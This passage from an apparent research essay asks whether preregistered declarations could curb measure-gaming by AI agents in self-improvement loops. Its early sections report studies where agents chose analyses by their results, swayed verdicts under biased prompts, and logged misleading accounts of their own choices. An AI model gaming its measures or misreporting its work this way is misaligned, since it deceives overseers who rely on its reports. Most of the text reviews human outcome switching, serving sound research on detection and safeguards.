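The last column applies in reverse the formula used for ten measures. It only illustrates the rates, because the agents' analyses overlapped and the agents did not always pick the best one. All the agents except Luna typically counted more than 300 tests in their own reports.

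When the researchers ran analyses that Luna had written for a version of this trial on new data with no effect, the analyses gave false positives only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time. The analyses themselves were therefore sound, and almost all of the excess came from choosing an analysis and testing it on the same data. This is good evidence for premise 2, since an analysis fixed in a declaration would have had the lower rate.

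The agents often recognized the problem. Sol and the two Claude models adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, but they never gave the adjusted p-value as the headline result. Depending on the agent, between 31% and 85% of the reports of significant findings opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding. The adjustments were also unreliable, because a valid one requires listing the possible tests before seeing the data. In another experiment, Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests when it repeated one task on different samples of the same data.

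An agent's account of its own choice can also mislead. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and asked it to lead with the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes. After the first, it wrote in its log that the rest were a "breadth check" that would not affect its decision, but it then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. The researchers reran Luna on many samples of the data. When this analysis gave a result at least as strong as the original, they estimated that Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose it as it was across all samples. A self-improving agent that describes its edits as following a plan could be wrong in the same way.

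### The effect of instructions

The agents' behavior varied across tasks. Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from a well-known 1994 study of fast-food jobs after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked agents for the most statistically compelling result they could justify. Sol was about twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked favorable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency, although it had reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials. On the full dataset, it explained that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 attempts would overstate the evidence. Sonnet sometimes recognized the study, but disguising the data made almost no difference.

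Telling an agent what to believe now has less effect on its findings. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which agents played opponents or supporters of immigration, 13 of 18 "opponents" running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a significant result supporting their side. None of the agents running on Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did, whichever side they played. Asking for something compelling, without assigning an opinion, overcame this resistance.

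Samuel Asher and five colleagues found a similar gap in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (February 2026). They gave the two coding agents data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents resisted plain pressure to produce a significant result, but they searched through many analyses for a large result when the prompt described this as a way to report uncertainty. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite this study and that of Luo and colleagues as showing that AI research systems p-hack "frequently and without human direction." This overstates the findings, because the designers had exposed the test scores in the Luo study, and the agents' behavior depended on the wording of the request in the Asher study.

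Instructions can also change an agent's verdict without changing its analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, describes a study in which a prompt that favored confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistics but left out the rule for deciding what counted as support. A declaration would prevent this if a program applied the declared rule, but not if the agent quoted and interpreted the rule itself.

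Premise 1 therefore holds under some conditions, since agents choose measures by their results when they have many to choose from and their instructions reward a positive finding. A loop in which the agent is asked to explain what each edit improved comes close to meeting both conditions. An agent asked to list newly passing and newly failing tasks has much less choice of measure.

### What a declaration would remove

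In principle, a complete declaration removes nearly all the gaming that comes from choosing a measure late. It would cut the false success rate in the ten-measure example from 40% to 5%, and Luna's from 98% to about 5%. A partial declaration removes less of it. If the agent names tasks solved as its measure but can later decide which of six programming languages to count, a useless edit will appear to succeed 26% of the time, assuming the results for each language are independent. The declaration therefore has to fix the tasks, the number of runs and the threshold as well as the measure.

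A declaration can also name the wrong measure. In a version of the simulated trial where the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, but the researchers knew which outcome to test. Luna always reported a significant effect, though in 12 of 99 datasets it chose an outcome that the program had not affected. An agent that declared debt in advance instead of employment would usually have found nothing. It could still report the effect on employment as an unplanned finding and test it in the next round.

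All of this assumes the agent has not already seen the result. Thomas and colleagues point out that ordinary preregistration gives little protection when a researcher can run a language model as often as they like before registering. They propose registering the whole procedure, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In one of their tests, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any finding that a substantial share were AI-written was false. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced the false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 74% of the time, or 73% in a second task. The false result carried over in the remaining cases, about a quarter, probably because some prompts push most models toward the same answer.

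A self-improvement loop can judge each edit on tasks that the agent has not yet run, since it cannot wait for a new model each time. The declaration could instead list earlier trial runs, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks human researchers to do with their pilot tests. The harness should then record those runs automatically, because an agent could leave some out.

A declaration also does not make the agent look for evidence against its edit. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that the missing evidence is often tests that nobody ran, and that agents should actively search for ways a claim could fail. Listing predicted regressions in a change manifest is a modest step in this direction, since the agent has to consider what its edit might break.

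A declaration helps less when the whole loop uses a single measure, because the agent cannot switch measures anyway. The chance that a useless edit gets through depends on the noise in that score and on the gate, and a declaration does not change it. The remaining problem is mostly selection among candidates, as in the experiment with reversed test scores, and addressing it calls for held-out tasks.

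The agent can still choose its explanation after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a pattern that is only luck, much as choosing among measures does. Suppose tasks can have any of 20 features, such as involving dates or needing a network connection, and each feature occurs independently in a quarter of the tasks. If four tasks newly pass by luck, the chance that at least three of them share a particular feature is about 5%, but the chance that at least three share any of the 20 features is about 65%. An agent that looks for a pattern afterwards will therefore usually find one, even though it would seldom have named the right feature beforehand by luck.

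## Whether researchers follow the plans they register

A declaration restrains an agent only if the agent keeps to it or somebody notices when it does not. This is premise 3 of the argument, and we can test it against the record of human researchers. Clinical investigators have registered their trials for about twenty years, and the law often requires this in the United States and elsewhere. Other researchers have compared thousands of these plans with the resulting papers.

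### Clinical trials

In 2009, Mathieu and four colleagues compared 147 adequately registered trials with their publications and found a different primary outcome in 46 of them (31%). *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and many later ones, and the rate seems to have hardly changed. For *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues randomly sampled 130 trials published in 2024. Investigators had registered 69 of them in advance, and 24 of those (35%) differed substantively from their registrations in the primary outcome, its measurement or its timing. The other 61 trials had no valid advance registration, although the journal's own instructions required it for 24 of them.

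In the most detailed check, *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at Oxford examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. For each trial they looked for a protocol dated before the start, or used the registry entry if there was none. They listed every planned outcome and searched the paper and its appendices for it. A second researcher checked the result, and a senior academic then repeated the extraction. They counted openly declared changes to outcomes as correct reporting, so their figures cover only undeclared changes.

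The investigators had planned 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes. In their papers, they left out 19 of the primary outcomes and 367 of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Only nine of the 67 trials needed no correction.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about the other 58. Their letters followed a template and listed only the outcomes that differed, so editors could dismiss little in them as opinion. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 sent to them. The *Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all seven of theirs online.

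Editors at *JAMA* replied that inaccurate registry entries were more of an issue for the people who oversee the registries. Editors at the *New England Journal* wrote that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the papers in the sample added an average of 5.4 unplanned ones. They also wrote that "any interested reader" could compare the documents. The comparison took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial and is easy to get wrong. When the journal's editors disputed the team's findings on one trial, they mistook a result from the fourth week of treatment for the planned measurement four weeks after treatment.

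The *Annals* editors made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship." But CONSORT, the reporting guideline that all five journals were listed as endorsing, already allows investigators to change an outcome if the paper says so and gives the reason. Registration had preserved the original plans, but most of the editors who learned of departures from them still did not correct the papers.

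Telling reviewers about the plan may not be enough either. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) describes a later experiment in which medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce the discrepancies.

The same review pooled 89 articles that compared plans with publications, nearly all of them in medicine. Other studies cover narrower areas. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, covered drug trials from early in the pandemic. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, covered 101 cancer trials. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* concerns studies that observe treated patients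 without randomly assigning the treatment. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, compared every saved version of the registry entries for trials at German university hospitals.

| Sample | Studies that changed a primary outcome | Changed studies that disclosed a change | Changes that favored significance, where the direction was clear |
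|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in the 2009 comparison | 46 of 147 (31%) | Not given | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| COVID-19 drug trials | 104 of 212 (49%) | 16 of 104 (15%) | Not given |
| Colorectal cancer trials | 23 of 101 (23%) | 0 of 23 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Cohort studies | 60 of 124 (48%) | 2 of 60 (3%) | 44 of 57 (77%) |
| German university hospitals | 161 of 292 (55%) | 2 of 161 (1%) | Not given |
| Pooled review of 89 articles | 29 to 37% | 4 to 19% | 49 to 66% |

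The pooled ranges describe uncertainty about the average. A single new article on primary outcomes could plausibly report anything from 10 to 68%, because articles cover different trials and define a change differently. The low disclosure rates vary less. In every sample that recorded disclosure, at least four in five studies with a change did not mention it.

The German rate is the highest partly because Holst and colleagues checked old versions of the entries, which investigators can update at any time. In 41 of the 292 trials (14%), the latest entry agreed with the paper but an earlier version did not, so checking only the latest entry would have missed the discrepancy.

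### Whether the changes flatter the result

If investigators changed outcomes without regard to the results, about half of the changes would still favor significance, because about half of trials reach it. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) reports significant results in 49% of the surveyed trials that had a clearly defined primary outcome. The 83% and 77% in the table are well above that benchmark. The pooled range of 49 to 66% is compatible with either no preference for significant results or a moderate one.

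A simple model turns these shares into an estimate. Suppose a fraction *q* of the changes always favor significance because investigators choose them for that reason, and the rest do so half the time. The share of changes that favor significance is then

*f* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which gives *q* = 2*f* − 1.

With *f* between 0.49 and 0.66, *q* is between zero and about a third. Roughly a third of trials change their primary outcome, so investigators would be choosing a flattering outcome in at most about one trial in ten.

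This may be too low, because a reader can judge the direction of a change only if the paper gives the relevant results, and an investigator may drop a disappointing outcome altogether. In the 2009 comparison, the direction was unclear in half of the 46 trials. Prieto and colleagues also describe a 2024 analysis of stroke trials in which dropped or demoted outcomes were associated with negative findings, and added or promoted ones with positive findings. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found changes in 130 of 389 trials, and the trials with changes reported larger treatment effects.

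On the other hand, Prieto and colleagues cite a review of 600 trials drawn from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Its researchers found a registry entry or protocol for only 123 of the trials. For these, they assessed whether the reporting of the primary outcome was likely to be biased, a narrower question than whether anything had changed. They judged 110 (89%) free of risk, seven at low risk and six (5%) at high risk. Investigators whose plans can be found may be more careful than most, but the result is close to the model's estimate.

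Financial motives do not clearly explain the pattern. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) found less switching in a sample of cancer drug trials when a company paid for the research (*Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*), and the pooled review's results are in the same direction. They suggest better planning as a reason, though companies may also leave more of their unfavorable trials unpublished. In Germany, however, Holst and colleagues found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to have discrepant registry entries.

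### Psychology and economics

Psychologists who preregister usually do so voluntarily, so they may follow their plans more closely. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) tested this on all 23 articles that earned the "Preregistered" badge of the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 38 plans in these articles, they excluded four because they could not tell which document was the final plan, and seven because the plan lacked a basic element such as the statistical analysis.

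Two raters compared the remaining 27 studies with their plans on six points: hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding participants, procedure and analysis. Two studies followed their plans on every point, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion rules (12).

These figures are weak evidence of dishonesty. The raters did not assess how much each deviation mattered, and some of the researchers argued that a small difference in sample size was not a deviation. The raters also changed 14 of their 162 ratings after hearing from the researchers. The sample dates from the first years of preregistration in psychology, and practice has probably improved. Claesen and colleagues cite a later review by Heirene and colleagues of 20 gambling studies, in which adherence rose between 2017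 and 2020, but 65% of the studies still had undisclosed deviations. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, followed their plans or disclosed every departure.

Researchers change their hypotheses as well as their methods. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the resulting articles. Of the studies, 52% omitted at least one registered hypothesis, 57% added at least one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. The team had expected added and changed hypotheses to have statistically significant results more often than the rest, but did not find enough evidence of this. Many of the additions may therefore be afterthoughts or requests from reviewers, but they still mislead readers who take them for predictions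 made in advance.

Economists and political scientists call their registrations pre-analysis plans. George Ofosu and Daniel Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans: An Early Stocktaking*, examined 195 plans from 2011 to 2016 for clarity and completeness, and compared 93 of them with the papers they led to. Over a third of the papers did not keep to the planned hypotheses. In 18% of the papers, researchers tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and in 82% of those papers they did not disclose this, similar to the silent additions in medicine.

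### Plans too vague to break

A plan that can be read in several ways is easy to follow. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, measured how much freedom plans leave researchers. They randomly sampled 53 plans in each of two formats from one public registry. The structured format asked 26 questions with detailed instructions, and an independent reviewer checked that the answers were complete. The unstructured format gave little guidance.

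Two coders scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit, such as how to handle outliers (extreme data points). A plan scored 0 if it did not mention outliers and 1 if it mentioned them without a reproducible rule. It scored 2 if it defined exactly what counted as an outlier and how to treat it, and 3 if it also ruled out any other treatment.

The structured plans scored higher, with a Cliff's delta of 0.49, which is the chance that a random structured plan outscores a random unstructured one, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, the structured plan would score higher in about three of four comparisons. But researchers chose their own format, and those who chose the structured one could win $1,000, so its questions may not explain the whole difference. Both formats left some choices open. In 86% of cases, the two coders disagreed about how many hypotheses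 a plan contained.

Trial registrations have the same weakness. Only 30 of the 124 cohort studies (24%) fully defined their primary outcome by stating what the investigators would measure, when, in what form, and how they would summarize it for each group. "Average change in pain score from the start to three months" comes much closer to a full definition than "pain" does. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when a treatment makes no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. An investigator who had registered only "bleeding" could have reported any of these results without departing from the plan.

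Vagueness also distorts the adherence rates. When Claesen and colleagues could not tell whether a study had departed from a loose plan, they recorded no deviation. Heirene and colleagues could not determine adherence for 40.6% of their ratings, because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked the necessary information. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reports substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials, but the most common type was a clearer or more specific definition of an outcome. If an investigator fills in a missing detail after registration, one review may therefore count this as following the plan and another as changing it. A strict template can also raise the apparent rate of departures, because it requires researchers to specify more details that they could later depart from.

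### Departures with good reasons

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Daniël Lakens (2024) argues that following a plan exactly sometimes makes a study worse. He discusses five situations: something unforeseen happens, the plan contains an error, the plan omits something, the data violate an assumption of the planned test, or a supporting hypothesis proves false. For example, if a researcher learns that a questionnaire did not measure what everyone thought it did, keeping it in the analysis would follow the plan but produce a meaningless number.

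Lakens argues that departing from a registered plan can be worthwhile if the test gains more in validity than it loses in severity. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it, and more valid the better it bears on the question. Choosing a new analysis after seeing the data usually makes the test less severe but may make it more valid. Readers can judge whether the departure was worthwhile only if the researcher reports it.

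One of the psychology papers in Claesen and colleagues' sample shows how to disclose a deviation from a registered plan. The researchers had planned to exclude participants who failed an attention check. They then found four more people who had clearly ignored the instructions, and excluded them too. They reported the two groups separately and added that keeping the four would not have changed any result.

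Many defensible departures from registered plans go unreported because editors or reviewers asked for them. Hopewell and colleagues surveyed trial authors published in 18 high-impact journals, and 258 (29%) replied. Editors or reviewers had asked 94 of them for additional analyses. Most complied, and about half of those who did said they mainly wanted to avoid rejection. Of the 94 published articles, 72 did not say that these analyses were unplanned. Only eight authors said anyone had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome. Peer review may therefore explain many unplanned analyses, but it can explain few of the switched primary outcomes in the table.

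Researchers also fear disclosing departures from their plans. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, 45% of those who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered said they had experienced this problem. Researchers have a reason not to disclose departures if readers penalize those who do and rarely discover the departures that go unreported.

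However, researchers can have a good reason for departing from a plan and still be acting in bad faith. If they look for flaws only in the measures that gave disappointing results, they will find real ones, and they will be able to defend each departure on its own. Reporting the planned analysis beside the new one limits the damage, because readers can see how much the departure changed the result.

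### When a program makes the comparison

A self-improvement loop removes several of these obstacles. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* found that investigators had not properly registered about a quarter of ethics-approved trials without industry sponsors. A loop can block testing of any edit without a declaration, and it can record a mismatch without an editor's consent.

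An automatic comparison is also more reliable. When Holst and colleagues compared registry entries with publications, their reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Checking whether task names match leaves no room for such disagreement. The loop also scores every task, so the agent cannot leave out a disappointing result, and if past declarations are read-only, it cannot change an old prediction.

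An agent can follow its plan and still miss its prediction, just as investigators who register deaths as their primary outcome and find no difference have followed their plan if they report that result. An agent departs from its declaration when it edits files it did not name, reruns tasks it said it would run once, or counts success differently. To test premise 3 in a loop, the program therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as the scores. The version history shows which files changed, and the harness can count the runs.

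A loop can therefore satisfy premise 3 for files, runs and named tasks even if the agent is no more faithful to its plans than human researchers are, because the program detects the departures. The ordinary-language parts of a declaration are harder to check, because a program cannot tell whether "weak error handling" before the test means the same as "missing retries" after it. If another language model makes that judgment, the loop again depends on an interpreter, as the reviews of human research do. Bakker and colleagues' results suggest that required fields will make declarations more specific but not complete.

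Automatic comparison also doesn't determine what happens after a mismatch is found. The journals mostly declined to act on the precise lists of discrepancies they received from the Oxford team. A loop can be just as lenient, as when TRIAGE marked a declaration "confirmed" although most of its individual predictions had failed.

If a loop penalizes every mismatch and the agent cannot hide any, the agent's easiest way to avoid penalties is to declare fewer effects or describe them more vaguely. Some mismatches will also have innocent causes of the kind Lakens describes. Suppose the retry function should fix task 19, but the server that the task depends on is down during the test. A program that checks only task names will record a failed prediction. Letting the agent explain the failure afterwards would restore much of the freedom that the declaration was meant to remove, so the harness should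 log the outage itself and rerun the task under the original declaration.

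## Whether preregistration makes research results more reliable

How often researchers depart from their registered plans doesn't show whether preregistration makes findings more reliable. Researchers can follow a plan exactly and still publish a false result, for example because the plan relied on a poor measure or too few participants. A plan that they partly ignore may still improve their work by preventing the worst abuses.

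The most direct check on a finding is to repeat the study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers. For about 55% of the claims, the new study found a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the project's 13 definitions of success. The project was not designed to test preregistration. Repeating studies is expensive, and most comparisons of preregistered and other studies instead count positive results, meaning those that support the researchers' hypothesis. The assumption is that researchers report fewer false positives when they cannot choose their analysis after seeing the data.

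A small calculation shows the limits of this measure. Let *h* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *w* the chance that a study detects a real effect (its power), and *e* the chance that a study of a false hypothesis comes out positive anyway. Then

share of results that are positive = *hw* + (1 − *h*)*e*

share of positive results that are true = *hw* / (*hw* + (1 − *h*)*e*).

With a power of 80%, these give:

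| Situation | True hypotheses (*h*) | False positive rate (*e*) | Positive results | Positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose the analysis late | 25% | 30% | 43% | 47% |
| Researchers fix the analysis in advance | 25% | 5% | 24% | 84% |
| They fix it, but test less plausible hypotheses | 10% | 5% | 13% | 64% |

Committing to an analysis in advance produces fewer positive results and makes each one more trustworthy. But positive results also become rarer when researchers test less plausible hypotheses, and in that case each one is less trustworthy. A drop in positive results is therefore a sign of more reliable research only if the hypotheses are about as plausible as before.

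### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

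Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if investigators had been free to present those outcomes as the main result, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000. It would have been between 48% and 56%, depending on how many of the two successful trials are among the twelve.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebos were used in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so the later treatments were not held to tougher comparisons. Industry support was common after 2000, but it should have raised the success rate. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that better routine care had left less for a new treatment to improve. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

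The outcomes measured also changed, but this does not explain the drop. About half of the earlier trials measured an intermediate sign such as blood pressure or artery wall thickness, which is easier to change than the number of deaths, while only four of the later trials did. Among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that measured deaths or illness, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

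The timing of registration is a more serious weakness. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if its entry preceded publication. Some investigators may therefore have registered their outcomes when the trial was well under way. Outcome switching also seems too rare to produce a fall of 49 percentage points. In the more recent samples described earlier, investigators chose a flattering outcome in at most about one trial in ten. Switching may have been more common before registries existed, when nearly a quarter of these papers did not specify a primary outcome. But the later trials' rate of 8% is low even for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favored the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the drop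 in the heart trials, but Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot establish a cause.

### Registered reports

The published record would still be misleading if all researchers followed their plans but journals rejected most negative results. Registered reports address both problems. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. If the reviewers and editor approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, though researchers may add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer it.

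*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen psychology papers. The result was positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies would need a power of 96% to reach it. If half the hypotheses were true and studies had a power of 80%, about 43% of results would be positive, which is close to the rate in registered reports.

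The gap does not show how much each safeguard contributes. Some of it may come from researchers choosing the format for claims they already doubt. Much of the rest may come from the promise to publish whatever the result. A self-improvement loop has no counterpart to that promise, because it records failed edits as well as successful ones. An agent's declaration could reproduce only the part of the effect that comes from fixing the analysis in advance.

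Registered reports also seem to be better studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. In half the pairs, the two papers shared a leading author or a journal, which makes it less likely that registered reports scored well merely because better researchers wrote them. The registered reports scored much higher for rigor, about the same for novelty and creativity, and no lower on any criterion. But reviewers could suggest corrections to the plans for registered reports before the studies began, and this advice may have helped more than committing to a fixed plan.

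Parapsychology offers an unusual test because most scientists think its hypotheses are false. If nobody can read minds or foresee the future, worse hypotheses cannot explain a lower rate of positive results in registered reports. The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced an early form of registered report at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared registered and unregistered papers from 17 years of the journal and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the format had reduced questionable research practices. The problem extends beyond parapsychology. *Study preregistration* recounts that critics responded to a leading psychology journal's publication of apparent evidence of precognition by pointing out that much mainstream research used similar methods.

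### Ordinary preregistration in psychology

Most psychologists who preregister do so without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such preregistration still helps by comparing 193 preregistered studies, each of which had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize, with 193 others. The team matched each one with the first unregistered paper in a database's list of related papers that was from the same year and reported new quantitative data.

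Results were positive in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, a difference that chance could explain. The studies differed more clearly in their planning. Researchers had used a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, in 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others.

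Earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in preregistered work. Two of them, by Toth and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz, combined ordinary preregistrations with registered reports.

| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, other | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis tested |
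| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | All formally stated hypotheses |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | First result on the main question |
| Van den Akker and colleagues (no registered reports) | 69% | 68% | First result for each registered hypothesis; nearly all results in other papers |

The last column explains part of the disagreement. In unregistered papers, van den Akker and colleagues counted both minor and central results. Minor results are probably positive less often, so this method may have hidden a real gap. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, which could have hidden a gap because bigger studies detect more real effects, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. Many of the preregistrations may also have been too weak to make a difference, since the 193 studies come from the larger sample described earlier, in which over half the studies left out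 at least one registered hypothesis.

The bigger samples themselves make results more reliable, because higher power raises the share of positive results that are true. This benefit comes from planning the study and would remain if nobody checked the plan. An agent could benefit similarly by working out, before testing an edit, how many runs it needs to tell a real improvement from noise.

### Bare registrations and full plans in economics

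Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyze it. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information, and a pre-analysis plan is optional. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compares trials registered with and without a plan. It uses 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

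A test statistic of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance. In a narrow band around 1.96, results above and below the threshold should be about equally common, unless researchers or journals favor significant ones. Within this band, results from registered trials were only 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered trials, a difference well within chance. Among registered trials, however, results were about 10 points less likely to be significant if the researchers had attached a plan.

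A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than an insignificant one. The ratio was 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for unregistered ones. Among registered trials, it was 1.38 for those with a plan and 2.09 for those without.

The evidence that detailed plans work and bare registrations do not is weaker than these figures suggest. In the full sample, trials with a plan had fewer results just past the threshold than trials with a bare registration, but no fewer than unregistered trials. The 10-point gap may therefore have more to do with the 39 bare registrations than with the plans. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers may register minimally to gain credibility without accepting any limits. They added the comparison of plans after colleagues suggested it, so it was not part of a detailed plan of their own, and they label it exploratory.

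Many registrations were too vague to restrict the researchers. Vague registrations covered 74% of the results in the corresponding articles, compared with 68% for specific ones, presumably because a broad phrase such as "health outcomes" matches more results.

Brodeur and colleagues warn that plans might stop being a sign of credibility if journals made them compulsory. They call this a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to satisfy it. At present, economists who write detailed plans mostly do so by choice, and those required to write one might do the minimum. The same could happen if designers require declarations from every agent.

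### The retraction of a paper on rigor

*High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023, seemed to provide strong evidence for preregistration. Protzko and colleagues tested 16 effects using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They found that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited these practices. The paper's 17 authors included Brian Nosek, whose definition of preregistration appears above, and one of the three researchers who wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

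Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the study was observational, so it could not show that the practices caused the high rate (quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research*, 2023). In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they also reported that the project had originally set out to study a different outcome, and that the team had not preregistered its analyses of replicability.

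Protzko and colleagues had written that they preregistered all their analyses. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman searched the project's public files for the plan. She found one document from 2018 and another from 2019, but neither appeared to describe the paper's main analysis. Both concerned the decline effect, the tendency of some findings to shrink as scientists keep studying them. About a year after the second document, the team added the notebooks containing the published results.

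The missing plan mattered because the team could have defined replicability in several ways. They counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if its result was inconsistent with the earlier study's. They also included laboratories' replications of their own findings, and combined repeated replications of one effect with replications of different effects. Each choice may be defensible, but without a plan nobody could tell whether the team had made it before seeing the results.

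The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months in which Hullman was a reviewer. She quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), and the concerns it lists include "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data." Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the team responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors."

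The retraction removes a piece of evidence for preregistration but is not evidence against it, since the 16 effects may be real. It also shows the risk of relying on the word "preregistered." Reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilot studies before publication, and the journal published the paper without it. Critics found the mismatch by comparing the files with the paper.

### Why it is hard to establish a cause

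Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in any of these comparisons. Van den Akker and colleagues note that people who choose to preregister may be more conscientious than others, or more junior. In economics, trials in the top five journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be registered, so stricter editors could account for some differences between registered and unregistered work. Reforms also tend to coincide. Around 2000, heart researchers had to adapt to trial registration, new reporting standards and closer supervision by their funder.

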